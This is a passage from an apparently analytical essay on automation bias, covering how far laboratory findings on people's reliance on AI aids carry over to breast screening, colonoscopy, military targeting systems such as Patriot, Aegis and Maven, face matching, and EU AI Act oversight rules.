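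Other programmes have reported gains with different procedures. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings when Denmark's national programme introduced AI, while false alarms fell. Radiologists in a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. A Korean trial is closer to an ordinary recognition task because a single reader uses the software. Detection in that trial was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI and 5.01 without, and recalls did not change significantly.

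In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, the radiologists did not see the AI's results when they read the mammograms, so the AI could not influence their individual readings. It could still influence the group discussion that followed. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high AI score sent a mammogram to this discussion even if no radiologist had selected it. One radiologist and the AI together detected about as many cancers as two radiologists, or more. The *Ten Years* review advises against averaging such trials, because they were designed to answer different questions.

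### What a short session leaves out

Laboratory participants usually spend less than an hour with an aid, work alone and have to choose one of the answers on the screen. These conditions can all affect how much they rely on the aid.

People at work have to justify their decisions. Almog's freelancers followed an aid less when an evaluator could see how often they did so, but workplace rules can make people follow an aid more. A MASAI radiologist who cleared a woman in the top 1% was departing from an instruction, whereas laboratory participants don't have to explain why they reject a suggestion. Blame may also depend on the type of mistake. In the cadet study, Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. This difference disappears in an experiment because pressing "hostile" is no more of an action than pressing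 "friendly".

Months of use can change people's expectations. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes research in which drivers who began with a more capable automated system tended to carry their trust over to other, possibly less capable ones. It also says that Tesla's then president became so comfortable while testing the company's Autopilot that he missed motorway exits because he was busy with emails and calls. Supervising a car is quite different from classifying an image, but both involve checking a system that is nearly always right.

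Long use of an aid might also weaken the skill needed to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to detect polyps, which are growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in the three months after.

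The rate fell by about a fifth, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changes the result. But every centre introduced AI at about the same time, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which strongly affects what they find. Doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully when the AI was off. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from another colonoscopy study.

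If doctors' unaided work gets worse once they are used to an aid, whatever the cause, a trial that compares their aided and unaided work will exaggerate the aid's benefit. In MASAI, the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose the group. There is no sign in the trial that their unaided reading deteriorated, but comparing their aided and unaided sessions could not reveal such a decline.

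Results can also be less favourable in routine use than in trials. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. In a three-month test in ordinary practice at Zhou's hospital, the rates were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the hospital stopped using the system.

Organisations often have more than one person check a decision. In MASAI, radiologists could send a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together. This can catch a mistake that one person made by following the aid, but is less likely to if everyone has seen the same suggestion. Second readers in the Swedish programme can see the first reader's assessment, so their answers are not independent even without AI.

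Most recognition experiments also don't let participants seek more information. A radiologist who cannot tell whether a shadow is cancer recalls the woman for further tests, so a mistaken suspicion mainly causes anxiety and expense. Military crews can also investigate further if they have time. A 1991 US Navy training manual, quoted in the Georgetown brief, tells crews to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that fails to identify itself as friendly. If time is short, they are to assume it is an enemy.

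### Patriot and Aegis

Military accidents provide some evidence of how these conditions affect reliance. The US Army's Patriot system and the US Navy's Aegis system both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire on them automatically. Their functions are very similar, but according to Kahn and colleagues, the Army encouraged its crews to rely on the system, while the Navy encouraged its crews to rely on people.

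The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance from the previous year had made automatic engagement the default, because ballistic missiles leave crews very little time. Critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of teaching crews to use their judgement. Crews also had a reason to trust the system, because it had been considered a success in the 1991 Gulf War.

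In some of the incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken engagement. This resembles over-reliance in a recognition task, but a laboratory participant can look at the image. An operator whose only evidence is a symbol on the system's own display may have no independent way to check the system's judgment. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and technical failures involving the system's displays, software and operating procedures.

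The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to the brief, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship a year earlier.

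Kahn and colleagues describe the crew in their cadet study as rejecting the system's output, which would be under-reliance. According to the 2024 brief, the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". These are different failures. People who consider a correct suggestion and reject it need better judgement about when to trust the aid, but a clearer display or a calmer room would help those who never take it in. Experimenters can check whether participants read the suggestion, whereas accident investigators have to reconstruct this afterwards.

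These cases make it plausible that defaults, training and doctrine affect how much crews rely on automation, but they cannot establish the size of the effect. The incidents are known because they ended in deaths, and nobody has a comparable count of the times crews correctly followed or overruled either system. Patriot crews also had to prepare for ballistic missiles, which justified more automation than a slow-moving contact would have.

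### Current deployments, borders and police searches

Kahn and colleagues report that US forces have used a newer system, the Maven Smart System, extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. It combines sensor data and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes. In earlier work with Maven, a US Army corps needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. Ukraine uses software such as Delta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions.

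These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often operators accept a wrong target or reject a right one. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioural research on automation bias in the military as limited. They also think that influential early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, were probably wrong to suggest that operators had only seconds to check each suggested target. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the important decision before any operator saw a suggestion, and experiments on individual operators would not capture it.

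Breast screening is comparatively easy to study because missed cancers usually come to light and doctors record them. At border checks, officers and researchers can count the travellers whom the software wrongly stopped, but they seldom learn about the impostors it wrongly admitted. Military targeting has the same problem when nobody can safely inspect what a strike has hit.

Police searches also differ from the usual face-matching task because the software compares an image of a suspect with a large database and returns the faces most like it. Even if the right person is not in the database, the officer sees people who resemble the suspect. These false matches should be harder to reject than randomly paired faces of different people. Officers may also be able to correct the mistake with other evidence, such as an alibi, if they look for it before making up their minds.

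Organisations could measure reliance by inserting test cases with known answers into ordinary work. Airports already insert such cases by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Adding a few wrong suggestions would show how often staff catch them, although the organisation would have to reveal each test before anyone acted on it.

### What is likely to carry over

The argument for applying laboratory results to high-stakes work is that suggestions influence people consistently. Experimenters have found this influence among students matching faces and specialists reading scans, often with suggestions assigned at random. People also tend to resist suggestions more when they are confident. Both tendencies make sense for anyone deciding under uncertainty, and there is no obvious reason for them to disappear when that person is tired, busy or responsible for a life. Any claim that soldiers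 or border officers are unaffected by wrong suggestions therefore needs evidence.

Applying a rate measured in the laboratory to high-stakes work is much riskier. The share of wrong suggestions that people follow depends on how convincing the errors are, how often they occur and what else people can check. In computer-aided detection, a forecast can be badly wrong even when only the share of cases with cancer changes. A finding that people rely on an aid too much or too little is no safer to apply, because it depends on how accurate both the people and the aid are in the new setting.

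A laboratory ranking of remedies may also not hold in high-stakes work, even if people respond to each remedy exactly as they did in the laboratory. Suppose there are two possible answers and, when an aid disagrees with people, they accept 80% of its correct suggestions and 50% of its wrong ones. A warning lowers these rates to 70% and 30%. The table shows how many final answers would be right in 100 disagreements.

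| | Aid right in 50 of 100 disagreements | Aid right in 90 of 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 65 | 77 |
| With the warning | 70 | 70 |

Experiments that deliberately include many wrong suggestions tend to favour remedies that make people more sceptical of the aid, such as a warning. An experimenter who made the aid wrong in half of all disagreements would recommend the warning, but a hospital whose aid was right in nine out of ten disagreements would do worse with it, unless following a wrong suggestion was much worse than rejecting a right one.

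Explanations are one example of a ranking that changed between analyses. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in *AutoAnalysis* they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The AI systems and tasks had also changed, and neither analysis can separate the effect of explanations from other differences between experiments.

### How policy uses the findings

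In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues conclude that keeping a person "in the loop", able to approve or stop what a system does, cannot prevent all accidents. They recommend qualification standards for users, consistent interface design and regular reviews of how organisations use automated systems. Their evidence comes mainly from accidents involving cars, airliners and missile defences. The recommendations are sensible responses to those accidents, but the evidence does not show what kind of qualification would work. The comparison of cadets with the public cannot show this either, because it did not vary training.

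International texts on military AI focus on over-reliance. A political declaration that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 calls for training to reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Kahn and colleagues in the cadet study, asks states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The concern is reasonable when a wrong suggestion could lead to an unlawful killing. But people in recognition experiments often lose more by rejecting correct suggestions than by accepting wrong ones. A state could follow such a text by teaching operators to distrust every suggestion, and they might then reject a correct warning that an aircraft is civilian.

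Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to remain aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on them, and to disregard or override their output. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since the students in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment followed some wrong labels even after being warned to check each pair of faces.

The same article has a more concrete rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border work. How much the rule helps depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each would accept a given kind of false match 30% of the time, and their errors were independent, both would accept it 9% of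 the time. If the same resemblance misled them both, they could both accept it up to 30% of the time. Hiding the first person's answer and the software's score from the second would remove two causes of shared mistakes, but they would still be comparing two faces that the software had selected for their similarity.
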